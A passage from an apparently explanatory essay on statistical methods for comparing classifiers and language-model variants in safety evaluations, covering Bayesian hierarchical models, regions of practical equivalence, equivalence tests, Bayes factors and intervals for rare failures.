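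The 2014 paper checks how much the prior matters by trying every possible position for the invented observation and reporting the lowest and highest resulting probabilities. In an example with 20 observations, the probability that one classifier was better ranged from 0.76 to 0.87. If the decision threshold, which is set by the losses, falls inside the range, the test gives no answer because the decision would depend on the prior. In those cases the ordinary Wilcoxon test did no better than random guessing.

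A more serious limitation is that the signed-rank test uses only one number per data set, so a 3-point difference on a suite of 20 items counts as much as one on a suite of 2,000.

### Many data sets: the hierarchical model

Corani, Benavoli and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling*, built a two-level model that also accounts for how noisy the results are on each data set.

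The lower level describes the results within each data set. The cross-validation differences on data set *i* scatter around a true difference δᵢ with standard deviation σᵢ and correlation ρ, as in the Bayesian correlated t-test.

The upper level describes how the true differences vary from one data set to another:

δᵢ ~ Student(δ₀, σ₀, ν).

Here δ₀ is the average difference over all data sets of this kind, including those nobody has tested, and σ₀ is the spread around it. ν controls how heavy the tails are. When ν is small, a few data sets can have differences far from the average without distorting the rest of the analysis. When ν is above about 30, the distribution is practically normal.

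All of these quantities are unknown, so they need priors.

| Unknown | Meaning | Prior |
|---|---|---|
| δ₀ | Average true difference | Uniform from −100 to +100 points |
| σ₀ | Spread of true differences between data sets | Uniform from 0 to 1,000 times the observed spread |
| σᵢ | Noise within data set *i* | Uniform from 0 to 1,000 times the average observed noise |
| ν | Weight of the tails | Gamma(α, β), with α uniform from 0.5 to 5 and β uniform from 0.05 to 0.15 |

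The first three priors are deliberately vague. Corani and colleagues found that lowering the factor of 1,000 to 100 left the posteriors for the spread and the noise unchanged. In the prior for ν, they treated α and β as unknown too, because they had found two reasonable priors in the literature and no good reason to prefer either.

This posterior has no simple formula, so a computer draws samples from it using Markov chain Monte Carlo. Each sample is one combination of values that fits the data and the priors. Sampling takes about three minutes on a laptop for 50 data sets.

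The analyst then uses the samples to predict the next, unseen data set:

1. Take one sample of δ₀, σ₀ and ν. Together they define a Student distribution for the true difference on the next data set.
2. Calculate how much of that distribution lies to the left of the ROPE, inside it and to the right.
3. Give one vote to the region with the largest share.
4. Repeat for 4,000 samples and divide each region's votes by 4,000.

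If one region has more than 95% of the votes, the analyst announces that verdict.

### What a 95% probability of equivalence means

The probability of equivalence obtained by counting votes is easy to mistake for the probability that the classifiers will be equivalent on the next data set. Corani and colleagues illustrate the procedure with three samples, whose shares for left, ROPE and right are (0.08, 0.90, 0.02), (0.05, 0.67, 0.28) and (1, 0, 0). The ROPE has the largest share in two of the three samples, so it gets two votes and the reported probability of equivalence is 67%. But the probability of equivalence on the next data set is the average of the three ROPE shares, which is 52%. For the right-hand region, the votes give 0% and the average gives 10%.

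The reported figure is therefore the probability that equivalence is the most likely outcome on a new data set, which can approach 100% even when equivalence itself is far from certain. In one of their simulations, the true differences fell inside the ROPE on 80% of data sets and outside it on 20%, yet with enough data sets every vote would go to the ROPE.

In a safety evaluation, this could hide the most important result. If the results followed the distribution in that simulation, a new variant would be worse than the current model by more than a point on one suite in ten, and the verdict would still be "practically equivalent". An evaluator can avoid this by also reporting the average shares, which takes no extra computation.

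Gardner and Brooks (2018), in *Evaluating Predictive Models of Student Success*, counted votes the same way when they compared 96 models for predicting student dropout across 48 online course sessions. All 4,560 pairwise comparisons took less than ten minutes, so computing time is not an obstacle.

### Shrinkage

The hierarchical model also estimates the difference on each individual data set, and it does so by pulling the observed differences towards their common average. In a simplified version of the model, the estimate for data set *i* is

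δ̂ᵢ = *w* × (observed difference on *i*) + (1 − *w*) × (average over all data sets),

with *w* = σ₀²/(σ₀² + σₙ²).

Here σₙ² is the variance of the observed difference around the true difference, and σ₀² is the variance of the true differences between data sets. When the measurements are precise, *w* is close to one and the estimates hardly move, but when they are noisy and the true differences vary little between data sets, *w* is close to zero and each estimate moves most of the way to the average.

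Corani and colleagues prove that this shrinkage reduces the mean squared error. The observed difference has an error of σₙ². The shrunken estimate has an error of *w*²σₙ² + (1 − *w*)²σ₀², which simplifies to *w*σₙ² and is smaller because *w* is less than one. The proof assumes that the analyst knows the mean and variance of the true differences, but it assumes nothing about the shape of their distribution.

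In practice the analyst has to estimate both, so Corani and colleagues checked the result with simulated data. The true difference on each data set was close to either 0.5 or 2 points, a two-peaked pattern that does not match the model's assumptions. Without shrinkage, the typical error was 1.9 points, larger than most of the true differences. Shrinkage reduced the typical error to 1.3 points with five data sets and 1.1 points with 50, cutting the mean squared error by about half and two-thirds, respectively.

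Shrinkage makes estimates more accurate on average across data sets, but it can make the estimate for an unusual data set less accurate. Suppose σ₀ and σₙ are both 2 points, so *w* is one half. If a variant is 6 points worse than the current model on a suite about biological weapons and equal to it on average, the shrunken estimate for that suite will be 3 points worse. This is an improvement if the 6-point difference was mostly bad luck, but a harmful mistake if it was real.

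### Simulations with a known answer

Corani and colleagues then compared the hierarchical model with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test on artificial classifiers whose true differences they knew. In each run, they drew a true difference for each of 10 to 50 data sets, generated the data, cross-validated both classifiers and applied the two methods. They repeated this 500 times per setting.

When the average difference was zero, the signed-rank test rejected the null hypothesis in about 5% of runs, as expected. The hierarchical model never indicated a difference, and with 50 data sets it indicated equivalence in about 70% of runs.

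They then set the average difference to half a point, which is real but inside the ROPE. With 50 data sets, the signed-rank test rejected the null hypothesis in about 25% of runs, and more often as the number of data sets grew. With the hierarchical model, they found practical equivalence in about 40% of runs and again never found a practical difference.

These rejections are correct, because the true difference isn't zero. The 40% result is more impressive, because the signed-rank test can never conclude that two classifiers are equivalent. Corani and colleagues considered running the test twice, with null hypotheses of plus and minus one point, and correctly objected that failing to reject both would not prove equivalence. They did not try a frequentist equivalence test, which would have been a fairer comparison.

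The Bayesian comparison has less power than the signed-rank test when the true difference is just outside the ROPE. Corani and colleagues tested average differences of 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3 points with 50 data sets. The signed-rank test detected the difference more often, especially at 1.5 points, but the two methods performed about equally well above 2 points. The loss of power is unavoidable because showing that a difference exceeds one point takes more evidence than showing that it exceeds zero. A safety team using a one-point ROPE is therefore likely to get no verdict on a variant that is 1.5 points worse than the current model.

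All of these runs gave the hierarchical model an advantage, because it assumes that the true differences follow a Student distribution, and Corani and colleagues drew them from a Cauchy distribution, which is a Student distribution with ν equal to one.

They also ran a harder test, in which the differences came from real algorithms. They created 54 settings for artificial data by varying the formula, the noise, the sample size and the number of irrelevant features. A linear classifier beat a decision tree by 2 points on average, and by more than one point in 65% of the settings. Each of 200 runs used 36 of the 54 settings. The signed-rank test detected the difference in 28% of runs and the hierarchical model in 27.5%, so using the ROPE reduced power very little here. Shrinkage reduced the squared error by about 60%.

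Corani and colleagues argue that the Bayesian result is still useful in the other runs, because a reader can compare the probabilities. In 11% of all runs, the linear classifier's superiority was at least 20 times as probable as either alternative, and in another 33% it was at least three times as probable. In 2%, the probabilities wrongly favoured equivalence by a similar margin. These comparisons are useful to someone who has to choose a model, but an outcome can be three times as probable as each alternative with a probability of only 60%, while the signed-rank test had to meet its usual 5% threshold. With a looser threshold, the signed-rank test would also have favoured the linear classifier more often.

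### Two nearly identical decision trees

On real data, the results of the significance test and the Bayesian methods differ most sharply for J48 and J48gr. Over the 54 data sets, the signed-rank test shows J48gr to be significantly more accurate, with a p-value that rounds to 0.00. The hierarchical model and the Bayesian signed-rank test both give a probability of 1.00 that the two classifiers are practically equivalent.

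J48gr was slightly ahead on most data sets, but nearly always by less than a point. The signed-rank test uses only the ranks of the differences, so consistent tiny wins are as significant as consistent large ones. The hierarchical model uses the actual sizes of the differences and shrinks them further towards a small average. The result stayed the same when Corani and colleagues narrowed the ROPE from one point to half a point either way.

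Both conclusions are correct, and which one is useful depends on the decision. A developer who can use J48gr at no extra cost should do so, because it is very probably a little better. One who would have to pay for the change can save the money. The same reasoning applies to two checkpoints of a language model, unless the average hides a large difference on one suite. Even for these two trees, the single-data-set test found a practical difference on one of the 54 data sets.

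### Where the Bayesian results disagree with each other

The two Bayesian methods for many data sets do not always agree. These are their results for AODE against J48, from the same cross-validation results:

| | AODE practically better | Equivalent | J48 practically better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian signed-rank test | 0.91 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Hierarchical model | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.03 |

Neither method reaches 95%, so the decision rule gives "no verdict" for both. But comparing the probabilities, as Corani and colleagues recommend, leads to quite different conclusions. A practical advantage for AODE is 35 times as probable as equivalence under the signed-rank test, whereas equivalence is slightly more probable under the hierarchical model.

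Benavoli and colleagues attribute the gap to noise within the data sets, and they prefer the hierarchical model because only it takes this noise into account. They did not test this explanation, but it is plausible, since the signed-rank test would count a few large but unreliable differences fully, while the hierarchical model would shrink them. They also describe the comparison of naive Bayes with AODE carelessly, writing that AODE is better in "almost 100%" of cases under the hierarchical model when their own table gives 72%, with 28% for equivalence. The signed-rank test gave 90%.

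The choice of prior can also affect the result. Corani and colleagues compared hidden naive Bayes with J48 twice, once using their flexible prior for ν and once using a simpler prior from the literature, Gamma(2, 0.1). The probability that hidden naive Bayes is practically better was 0.87 with the flexible prior and 0.95 with the simpler one, while the probability of equivalence fell from 0.10 to 0.02. The choice between two defensible priors therefore determined whether the result was well short of the threshold for a verdict or right at it. Changing the prior had little or no effect on four of the other five pairs they checked. It had a moderate effect on the fifth, hidden naive Bayes against J48gr, where the probability rose from 0.90 to 0.95.

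They take the discrepancy as a sign that the true differences don't follow a Student distribution, and they prefer the flexible prior because it fits better. They judged the fit by eye, comparing each version with the shrunken estimates. This check is reasonable but not independent, because those estimates come from the model itself. Since the prior on the tails mattered even with 54 data sets, an evaluator with a handful of suites should expect it to matter more and should publish the result under several priors.

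### The methods in use

The Python library *baycomp* runs these comparisons in a line or two of code. It takes two lists of scores and a ROPE chosen by the user, and returns the three probabilities. Without a ROPE, it returns only the probabilities that each classifier is better. The choice of test matters here too. In the library's own example, which compares naive Bayes with J48, the signed-rank test gives a 76% probability that J48 is practically better. The simpler sign test, which only counts how many differences fall in each region, gives 60%.

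Researchers have begun to use these methods on language models. *SELU* (2025), a benchmark of how well models understand text about software engineering, applied the Bayesian signed-rank test to scores on 20 tasks, with a ROPE that depended on how much the scores varied. *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (2026) compared ways to detect and alter features inside language models. It used a fixed ROPE of 0.01 and the 95% rule, and left a comparison unresolved when no outcome met that rule. It counted each combination of model and task as one observation, which avoids treating thousands of related examples as independent.

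All of these methods compare two models at a time, which makes a full ranking difficult. *Benchmarking Pretrained Molecular Embedding Models For Molecular Representation Learning* (2025), which uses a different Bayesian method with a ROPE, points out that practical equivalence is not transitive. Suppose three variants have true failure rates of 3.0%, 3.8% and 4.6%, and the ROPE is one percentage point. The middle variant is equivalent to both of the others, but those two are not equivalent to each other. Any grouping of the three into ties must either separate two equivalent variants or join two that differ. The paper instead orders the models by estimated ability and reports the pairwise probabilities next to the ranking.

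## Does the gain come from Bayesian inference or from the region of equivalence?

The Bayesian papers replace p-values with posterior probabilities and the hypothesis of exactly zero difference with a range of differences too small to matter. Because they make both changes at once, their comparisons with significance tests can't show which change brought the benefit. Corani and colleagues partly concede this when they attribute the hierarchical model's low rate of false alarms at least partly to its use of an interval. A fairer comparison would use the same interval in the frequentist test.

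Sadeqi Azer, Khashabi and colleagues (2019), in *Not All Claims are Created Equal*, list the handling of margins as a strength of Bayesian methods. In their example, one question-answering system answers 72.4% of 2,376 questions correctly and another answers 68.9%, and the researcher wants to claim a lead of at least one point. A frequentist can also test this claim, by taking "the lead is at most one point" as the null hypothesis. If the two sets of answers are treated as independent, the observed lead is 2.5 points above that limit with a standard error of 1.3 points, so *p* is about 0.03. With a flat prior, the posterior probability of a lead above one point is about 97%.

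### Frequentist tests with a margin

The usual frequentist equivalence test is called *two one-sided tests*, or TOST. The evaluator chooses a margin *m* and tests two null hypotheses: that the new variant's failure rate is higher than the current model's by *m* or more, and that it is lower by *m* or more. Rejecting both leaves only differences smaller than *m*. If *d* is the observed difference and SE its standard error, the two test statistics are

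*z*(upper) = (*m* − *d*)/SE and *z*(lower) = (*d* + *m*)/SE,

and both must exceed 1.645, the one-sided 5% threshold. Running two tests does not double the risk of error. A true difference can't lie beyond both ends of the margin at once, so a false verdict of equivalence always requires rejecting one particular true hypothesis, which happens at most about 5% of the time. An evaluator gets the same verdict by checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −*m* and *m*.

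The non-inferiority test uses only the upper half of TOST, so a much safer variant can pass it while failing TOST.

Suppose a new variant and the current model answer the same 2,000 items and disagree on 74, of which 39 count against the new variant and 35 against the current model. The difference is 0.2 points with a standard error of 0.43. McNemar's large-sample test gives *p* = 0.64, which is inconclusive. With a one-point margin, *z*(upper) is 1.86 (*p* = 0.031) and *z*(lower) is 2.79 (*p* = 0.003), so the evaluator can reject a difference of one point or more in either direction and conclude that the two models are equivalent within that margin. The 90% interval runs from −0.51 to +0.91 points.

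Safety researchers already use this method. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned small models on medical advice, some of it harmful, and measured how much their behaviour changed on unrelated questions. When he found no change, he reported the smallest range around zero that contained the 90% interval, so that readers could apply their own margin. One model trained on 75% harmful advice gave aligned answers about self-interest 1.2 points less often than a version trained only on good advice. The 95% interval, from −3.2 to +1.4, was well inside the five points Kaplan used as a reference. But the model had reasoned before answering, and with reasoning switched off the gap was 30 points, so an equivalence verdict, whether frequentist or Bayesian, covers only the conditions tested.

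### Running the signed-rank test twice

An evaluator can show equivalence with two one-sided signed-rank tests, one at each edge of the ROPE, but only if they reject both "worse by at least a point" and "better by at least a point". Corani and colleagues dismissed the idea of using two signed-rank tests because failing to reject both hypotheses proves nothing, but an equivalence test relies on rejecting them.

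If a new variant's failure rate differs from the current model's by 0.6, 0.3, 0.1, −0.2 and −0.4 points on five suites, the ordinary signed-rank test gives *p* = 0.81. To test the hypothesis that the variant is better by at least a point, we add one to every difference. All five become positive, which has a probability of 1/32, or 0.031, if the typical difference is −1. To test the hypothesis that it is worse by at least a point, we subtract one from every difference. All five become negative, with the same p-value. We therefore reject both hypotheses and conclude that the two models are equivalent to within a point.

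If the first difference had been 1.2 points instead of 0.6, the second test would have given a p-value of 2/32, or 0.0625, and the evaluator could not have claimed equivalence. With 50 suites, one such exception would hardly affect the result, because the signed-rank test concerns the typical suite and assumes that the differences are spread symmetrically around it. So a signed-rank TOST can hide one dangerous suite, as the hierarchical model can.

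A large-sample calculation gives a rough estimate of how a signed-rank TOST would have performed in the simulations by Corani and colleagues. It assumes the same measurement noise as in their shrinkage experiment, which generated its classifiers by the same procedure. On 50 data sets with an average difference of zero, the calculation suggests that the TOST would have found equivalence in about 80% of runs, compared with 70% for the hierarchical model. With an average difference of half a point, the figures are about 45% and 40%. The test was not actually run, and the two methods answer slightly different questions, since the hierarchical model predicts the next data set. Still, the calculation gives no sign that the ability to detect equivalence depends on Bayesian inference.

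The same goes for J48 and J48gr, the two nearly identical decision trees. Nearly all their differences were smaller than a point, so a signed-rank TOST on the 54 data sets would almost certainly find them equivalent.

### An exact link for cross-validated classifiers

For a single data set there is no need to estimate, because the Bayesian correlated t-test and the corrected t-test use the same curve. The flat prior behind this match, which Benavoli and colleagues call the *matching prior*, treats every mean difference as equally likely and every order of magnitude of the noise as equally likely. The posterior for the true mean difference μ is then

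μ ~ Student( *n* − 1 degrees of freedom, centre *d̄*, squared scale σ̂²(1/*n* + ρ/(1 − ρ)) ).

The frequentist centres this curve on a hypothetical value of μ and asks how far away the observed mean lies. The Bayesian centres it on the observed mean and asks how far away μ might lie. The two areas are equal because the curve is symmetric.

This is true at the edges of the ROPE as well as at zero. The posterior probability above the upper edge is the p-value for the hypothesis that μ is at or above that edge, and likewise below the lower edge. Therefore

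P(equivalent) = 1 − *p*(upper) − *p*(lower).

On the *anneal* data set, AODE has a 95.4% probability of being more than one point better than naive Bayes, which corresponds to *p* = 0.046 in a one-sided test of the null hypothesis that its lead is at most one point.

The formula also shows that a frequentist using the same margin could have reached every verdict that the Bayesian test reached in the 540 comparisons of classifiers. Under the 95% rule of Benavoli and colleagues, equivalence requires the two p-values to add up to less than 0.05, whereas TOST only requires each to be below 0.05. TOST would therefore have found all 80 of their equivalences, and perhaps a few more. One-sided tests against the edges of the ROPE would have found the same 142 practical differences.

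### An exact link for paired failures

McNemar's test is similarly linked to the simplest Bayesian analysis of two models that answer the same items. Each item falls into one of four cells: both models fail, only the new variant fails, only the current model fails, or neither fails. The analysis uses a uniform prior, which treats every combination of four cell probabilities that add up to one as equally likely. Of the discordant items, let *b* be the number that only the new variant fails and *c* the number that only the current model fails.

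The variant is really worse if and only if φ, the share of discordant items in the wider population that would count against it, is above one half. Under the uniform prior, the posterior for φ is a Beta(*b* + 1, *c* + 1) distribution, which does not depend on the items where the models agree.

Suppose *b* is larger than *c*, so the variant looks worse. The probability that it is really safer is the probability that φ is below one half, which we can find in two steps.

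1. Draw *b* + *c* + 1 random numbers evenly between 0 and 1. The one in position *b* + 1, counting from the smallest, also follows a Beta(*b* + 1, *c* + 1) distribution. It is below one half exactly when at least *b* + 1 of the numbers are. Each number has an even chance of being below one half, so this is the probability of at least *b* + 1 heads in *b* + *c* + 1 fair coin tosses.
2. Set the last toss aside. There are two ways to reach *b* + 1 heads: more than *b* heads in the first *b* + *c* tosses, or exactly *b* followed by one more. If *X* is the number of heads in the first *b* + *c* tosses, the probability is P(*X* > *b*) + ½ P(*X* = *b*).

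That last expression is the one-sided mid-p of McNemar's test, which counts the observed split at half its probability.

In the running example, *b* is 4 and *c* is 1. The Bayesian probability is the chance of at least five heads in six tosses, which is (6 + 1)/64 = 7/64, or about 0.11. The frequentist mid-p is the same, since 1/32 + ½ × 5/32 = 7/64. Anyone who accepts the prior can therefore read this number as an 11% probability that the apparently safer current model is the more dangerous one.

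Announcing a difference only when the probability of having the direction wrong is below 2.5% under this posterior gives the same decisions as the two-sided mid-p test at the 5% level. This rule therefore has the same frequentist properties as the test, including a false alarm rate that never exceeded 5% in the simulations by Fagerland and colleagues.

The exact test also has a Bayesian counterpart, but with an odd prior. The test's one-sided p-value here is 6/32, or 0.19. A Bayesian analysis gives the same number if it starts with one imaginary discordant item against the current model and none against the variant. In effect, the exact test always uses a prior that favors the model that appears worse in the data.

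This link covers only the direction of the difference, while a ROPE concerns its size, which also depends on how many items the models agreed on and how the prior treats those items.

### Two ways to use a ROPE

"Bayesian comparison with a ROPE" can mean two decision rules. The psychologist John Kruschke is the best-known advocate of the first, which uses the *highest-density interval* (HDI), the shortest range that holds a stated share of the posterior probability. In Kruschke (2018), *Rejecting or Accepting Parameter Values*, the analyst declares equivalence if the whole 95% HDI lies inside the ROPE, declares a difference if it lies entirely outside, and otherwise stays undecided. The 95% rule of Benavoli and colleagues instead uses the posterior probability inside the ROPE.

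If a 95% interval fits inside the ROPE, the ROPE must hold at least 95% of the probability, but the reverse need not be true. The two variants tested on 2,000 items show the difference:

| Rule, with a flat prior and a one-point margin | What it looks at | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| TOST | 90% interval: −0.51 to +0.91 | Equivalent |
| Posterior probability in the ROPE | 96.6% | Equivalent |
| Kruschke's rule | 95% HDI: −0.64 to +1.04 | Undecided |

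Kruschke's rule is the strictest here because it amounts to TOST with a threshold of 2.5% on each side instead of 5%.

Liao, Midya and Berg (2019), in *Connecting Bayes factor and the Region of Practical Equivalence (ROPE)*, prefer to report the probability itself. They point out that "undecided" covers both an HDI that almost fits inside the ROPE and one spread evenly across its edge. According to *Bayesian Decisions using Regions of Practical Equivalence (ROPE)* by Schwaferts and Augustin, Kruschke also mentions such a rule in his supplementary material.

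*The HDI + ROPE Decision Rule Is Logically Incoherent* raises the deeper objection stated in its title and offers a repair. One problem is easy to reproduce with the model that failed none of 30 items. With a uniform prior on its failure rate, the 95% HDI runs from 0 to 9.2%, so under the rule the analyst would accept that the rate is below 10%. If the analyst instead works with the log-odds of failure, as many statistical models do, the upper end of the HDI corresponds to a rate of about 14%. The rule now gives no decision, although neither the data nor the prior has changed. The posterior probability that the rate is below 10% is 96% on both scales, which makes it the better choice for a safety threshold.

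### Bayes factors

Another Bayesian method uses the *Bayes factor*, which measures how much better one hypothesis predicted the data than another. For a ROPE, it compares "the difference is inside" with "the difference is outside". Liao and colleagues show how it relates to the posterior probability:

Bayes factor for equivalence = (posterior odds of equivalence) / (prior odds of equivalence).

The Bayes factor measures how much the data changed the odds of equivalence, so it can be high even when the posterior probability of equivalence is low. In the running example on 100 prompts, that posterior probability was only 15% under a flat prior. If the prior treated every difference from −100 to +100 points as equally likely, the ROPE had a prior probability of 1%, and the data raised the odds of equivalence about 17-fold. An evaluator who treats a Bayes factor above 10 as strong evidence would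 declare the two models equivalent, although the variant is probably worse by more than a point.

With a prior that runs only from −10 to +10 points, the Bayes factor falls to about 1.6, while the posterior probability hardly changes. A wide prior makes equivalence look well supported, so anyone who uses Bayes factors for a safety claim has to justify the prior's width.

### A simulation and a dispute

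Linde, Tendeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Decisions about equivalence*, compared TOST at the 5% level, Kruschke's rule with a 95% HDI, and Bayes factors with thresholds of 3 and 10. They simulated two groups of 50 to 500 normally distributed observations each. The true difference ranged from 0 to 0.5 standard deviations and the margin from 0.1 to 0.3. With small samples, TOST and Kruschke's rule rarely detected equivalence when it existed. The Bayes factor detected it more often, and Linde and colleagues recommended that researchers rely on it more.

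Campbell and Gustafson (2021), in *re:Linde et al. (2021)*, suspected that the Bayes factor simply had a looser standard for declaring equivalence. In some of the original settings, it had declared equivalence more than 60% of the time when the true difference was not inside the margin. They repeated the study with 25,000 data sets for each of 1,836 scenarios, adjusting the thresholds so that each Bayesian method would wrongly declare equivalence exactly 5% of the time when the true difference equaled the margin.

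After this adjustment, the Bayes factor, Kruschke's rule and a refined frequentist test found true equivalence almost equally often in every scenario, and the width of the prior no longer mattered. But the adjusted thresholds were far from the customary ones. Kruschke's rule required intervals holding 34% to 94% of the posterior, and the Bayes factor required thresholds between 4 and 196. With 100 observations per group and a margin of 0.3, the adjusted thresholds were a 91% HDI and a Bayes factor of 58.

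TOST did worse than the others on small samples because no result can satisfy it when the 90% interval is wider than the ROPE. In the running example, that interval is about 7 points wide and the ROPE is only 2. The refined frequentist test avoids this problem by requiring that the observed difference be smaller than 95% of the differences expected in repeated samples if the true difference were at the margin. In one of Campbell and Gustafson's examples, with groups of 40 and 26, the refined test gives *p* = 0.013 and TOST gives *p* = 0.054.

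The refinement is a poor choice for a small safety suite, where TOST's inconclusive result is more useful. With 100 prompts and about five discordant items, the observed difference would have to be below 0.15 points for the refined test to declare equivalence, so only an exact tie would qualify. The test assumes a continuous score, but failures come in whole items, so an exact tie would occur in about one experiment in six even if the variant were truly worse by a full point. Even with a continuous score, the test would declare two identical models equivalent only 5.5% of the time, barely more often than it would wrongly do so for models that differ by one point.

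In their reply, *Practical Implications of Equating Equivalence Tests*, Linde and colleagues argued that the calibrated results have little bearing on how people use these methods. Researchers do tend to use a 95% HDI or a Bayes factor of 3 without calibrating either. In safety evaluations, however, this counts against Linde and colleagues' own recommendation, because with the usual settings the Bayes factor is the method most likely to pass a model that differs by more than the margin, and Kruschke's rule is the least likely.

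Campbell and Gustafson do see a difference of principle. A frequentist holds the rate of false verdicts constant across sample sizes, whereas a Bayesian minimises average loss, so the error rate varies with the sample size. You could tell which a researcher was only by seeing how they handled both a small sample and a large one.

### What remains distinctively Bayesian

The margin, then, makes it possible to declare equivalence and ignore trivial differences. The most obvious contribution of Bayesian inference is a direct probability. "There is a 96.6% probability that these variants differ by less than a point" is easier to act on than two p-values, even when it comes from the same arithmetic. However, its meaning depends on the prior and the model. Wainer (2016), in *Comparison of 14 different families of classification algorithms on 115 binary datasets*, described frequentist equivalence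 tests but chose a Bayesian analysis with a ROPE of 1.12 points. The probability that the two best classifiers were equivalent was 83% when he assumed normally distributed errors and practically 100% when he allowed heavier tails. He reported the lower figure as a precaution.

An informative prior can change a result much more. Suppose earlier updates of a model typically changed its failure rate by about one point in either direction, so the developer uses a normal prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of one point. In the running example, the observed rise was 3 points with a standard error of 2.2. Because the prior is more precise than the data, the estimate drops to 0.5 points.

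| | Practically worse | Equivalent | Practically better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat prior | 81% | 15% | 4% |
| Prior from earlier updates | 29% | 66% | 5% |

If the new update resembles the old ones, the second row gives the better forecast. But if it involved a new kind of training, the prior adds reassurance that the evidence doesn't justify. TOST and the non-inferiority test don't use a prior, which a regulator may consider an advantage when the developer would choose it.

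Pooling information across suites also fits naturally into Bayesian inference, because the hierarchical model estimates the prior from the other suites. Frequentists can pool too, by fitting multilevel models with shrinkage. But the Bayesian version carries the uncertainty about the common average and spread through to the final probabilities, which matters most when there are few suites.

A developer can also combine the posterior with losses to choose an action. Suppose the developer thinks the new variant is useful enough to justify one extra failure per hundred prompts, and that each further failure does the same amount of harm. The developer should then ship if the expected rise in the failure rate is below one point. The expected rise is 3 points with the flat prior, so the developer should keep the current model, but it is 0.5 points with the prior from earlier updates, so the developer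 should ship. The developer couldn't make this trade-off with a p-value, but the decision here depends more on the earlier updates than on the 100 prompts.

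## What can either method conclude from few items and rare failures?

Many of the Bayesian and frequentist figures so far are based on approximating the chance error in a score with a normal curve whose width is the standard error. The central limit theorem justifies this when there are many items and a fair number of failures, but a safety suite often has neither.

### When nothing fails

The usual standard error of a failure rate is √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*), where *p̂* is the observed rate and *n* is the number of items. If a model fails none of 50 items, the standard error is zero and the 95% interval runs from 0 to 0, which wrongly implies certainty that the model never fails. With one failure, the interval runs from −1.9% to 5.9%, although a failure rate can't be negative. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) found both faults in real results from a tool-use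 benchmark with 20 questions.

The *Wilson interval*, which dates from 1927, avoids them by calculating the standard error differently. For each candidate rate *p*, it asks whether the observed rate lies within 1.96 standard errors of *p*, using the standard error that *p* itself implies. The rates that pass this check form the interval

[ *p̂* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z* √( *p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²) ) ] / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

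When there are no failures, the lower end is zero and the upper end simplifies to *z*²/(*n* + *z*²). For 50 items that is 3.84/53.84, or 7.1%.

The Bayesian version is the *Beta-Bernoulli* model. With a uniform prior on the failure rate and *k* failures in *n* items, the posterior is a Beta(1 + *k*, 1 + *n* − *k*) distribution. After 50 items with no failures, the probability that the rate is below *x* is 1 − (1 − *x*)⁵¹, so there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 5.7%. Bowyer and colleagues instead exclude 2.5% of the posterior on each side, which gives an interval from 0.05% to 7.0%. The upper end is nearly the same as that of the Wilson interval, but an interval built this way can never include a failure rate of exactly zero.

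With no failures in the data, the result depends heavily on the prior. The table gives the failure rate that the model stays below with 95% probability.

| Prior on the failure rate | Before any data | After 50 clean items |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 95% | 5.7% |
| Beta(½, ½), the *Jeffreys* prior | 99% | 3.8% |
| Beta(1, 99), with an average of 1% | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The uniform and Jeffreys priors are both standard choices for someone who claims no prior knowledge, but one gives a limit 1.5 times as high as the other. The last prior is equivalent to adding 98 imaginary clean items to the uniform prior. A developer who used it could report a limit of 2%, but most of the reassurance would come from the prior rather than the evaluation.

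### How often the intervals contain the true rate

To compare the methods, Bowyer and colleagues simulated 80,000 evaluations with 3, 10, 30 or 100 items. They drew 100 true success rates evenly between 0 and 1, then generated 200 data sets of each size for every rate. Even at 100 items, normal intervals meant to contain the true rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. The *bootstrap*, which resamples the observed items many times and measures how much the score varies, also fell short. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals contained the true rate close to 95% of the time at every size.

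The Bayesian result was guaranteed in advance because the true rates were drawn from the same uniform distribution used as the prior. When true rates come from the prior, 95% credible intervals contain them 95% of the time on average, however small the samples. The Wilson result had no such guarantee, so it is the more informative of the two.

Bowyer and colleagues tested this weakness by keeping the uniform prior and changing the true success rates. They drew the rates from narrower distributions, centred near 17%, 50% and 83%, and also fixed them at 50%, 80% and 95%. With the narrower distributions, the Bayesian intervals were too wide, which is safer than being too narrow, and the problem shrank as items were added. These tests reasonably address the weakness for ordinary benchmarks, but the highest fixed success rate, 95%, still means a 5% failure rate, and many safety evaluations deal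 with rarer failures.

For a single failure rate we can work out the coverage exactly. These are the figures for nominal 95% intervals on 100 items:

| True failure rate | Normal interval | Wilson interval | Uniform prior, 2.5% on each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 92% | 92% |
| 3% | 80% | 97% | 97% |
| 10% | 93% | 94% | 94% |

So results for rare failures are much worse than the 92.5% average. At a true rate of 1%, 37% of evaluations have no failures, and each gives a useless interval from 0 to 0. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals perform equally well here because they are nearly identical.

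With even fewer items, the Wilson and Bayesian intervals can differ in coverage. In simulations by Arawjo, with true rates as low as 2%, the lowest coverage in any scenario was 91% for Wilson, 81% for the uniform prior and 17% for the normal interval. The 81% probably comes from evaluations with ten items and a true rate of 2% (or 98%, by symmetry). One failure in ten puts the lower end of the Bayesian interval at 2.3%, just above the true rate, so the interval misses whenever there is at least one failure, which happens 18% of the time. The shortest 95% credible interval for the same posterior starts below 1% and would have contained the true rate. How an evaluator chooses the interval from the posterior can therefore matter as much as the choice between Bayesian and frequentist statistics.

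### Items that come in groups

Many suites contain several versions of each scenario. Bowyer and colleagues simulated this by giving each group of items its own success rate, which varied around an overall rate. Both the ordinary normal interval and the one using Miller's clustered standard error had poor coverage on small samples. Only a Bayesian model that included the groups had the right coverage at every sample size. Bowyer and colleagues knew of no readily available frequentist method designed for such data.

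The Bayesian model again had the advantage of a correct prior. Its coverage stayed close to ideal when the true overall rates were changed, but the simulations still drew the amount of variation between groups from the distribution that the model assumed. An evaluator with five scenarios has little data on that variation and so depends heavily on the assumption.

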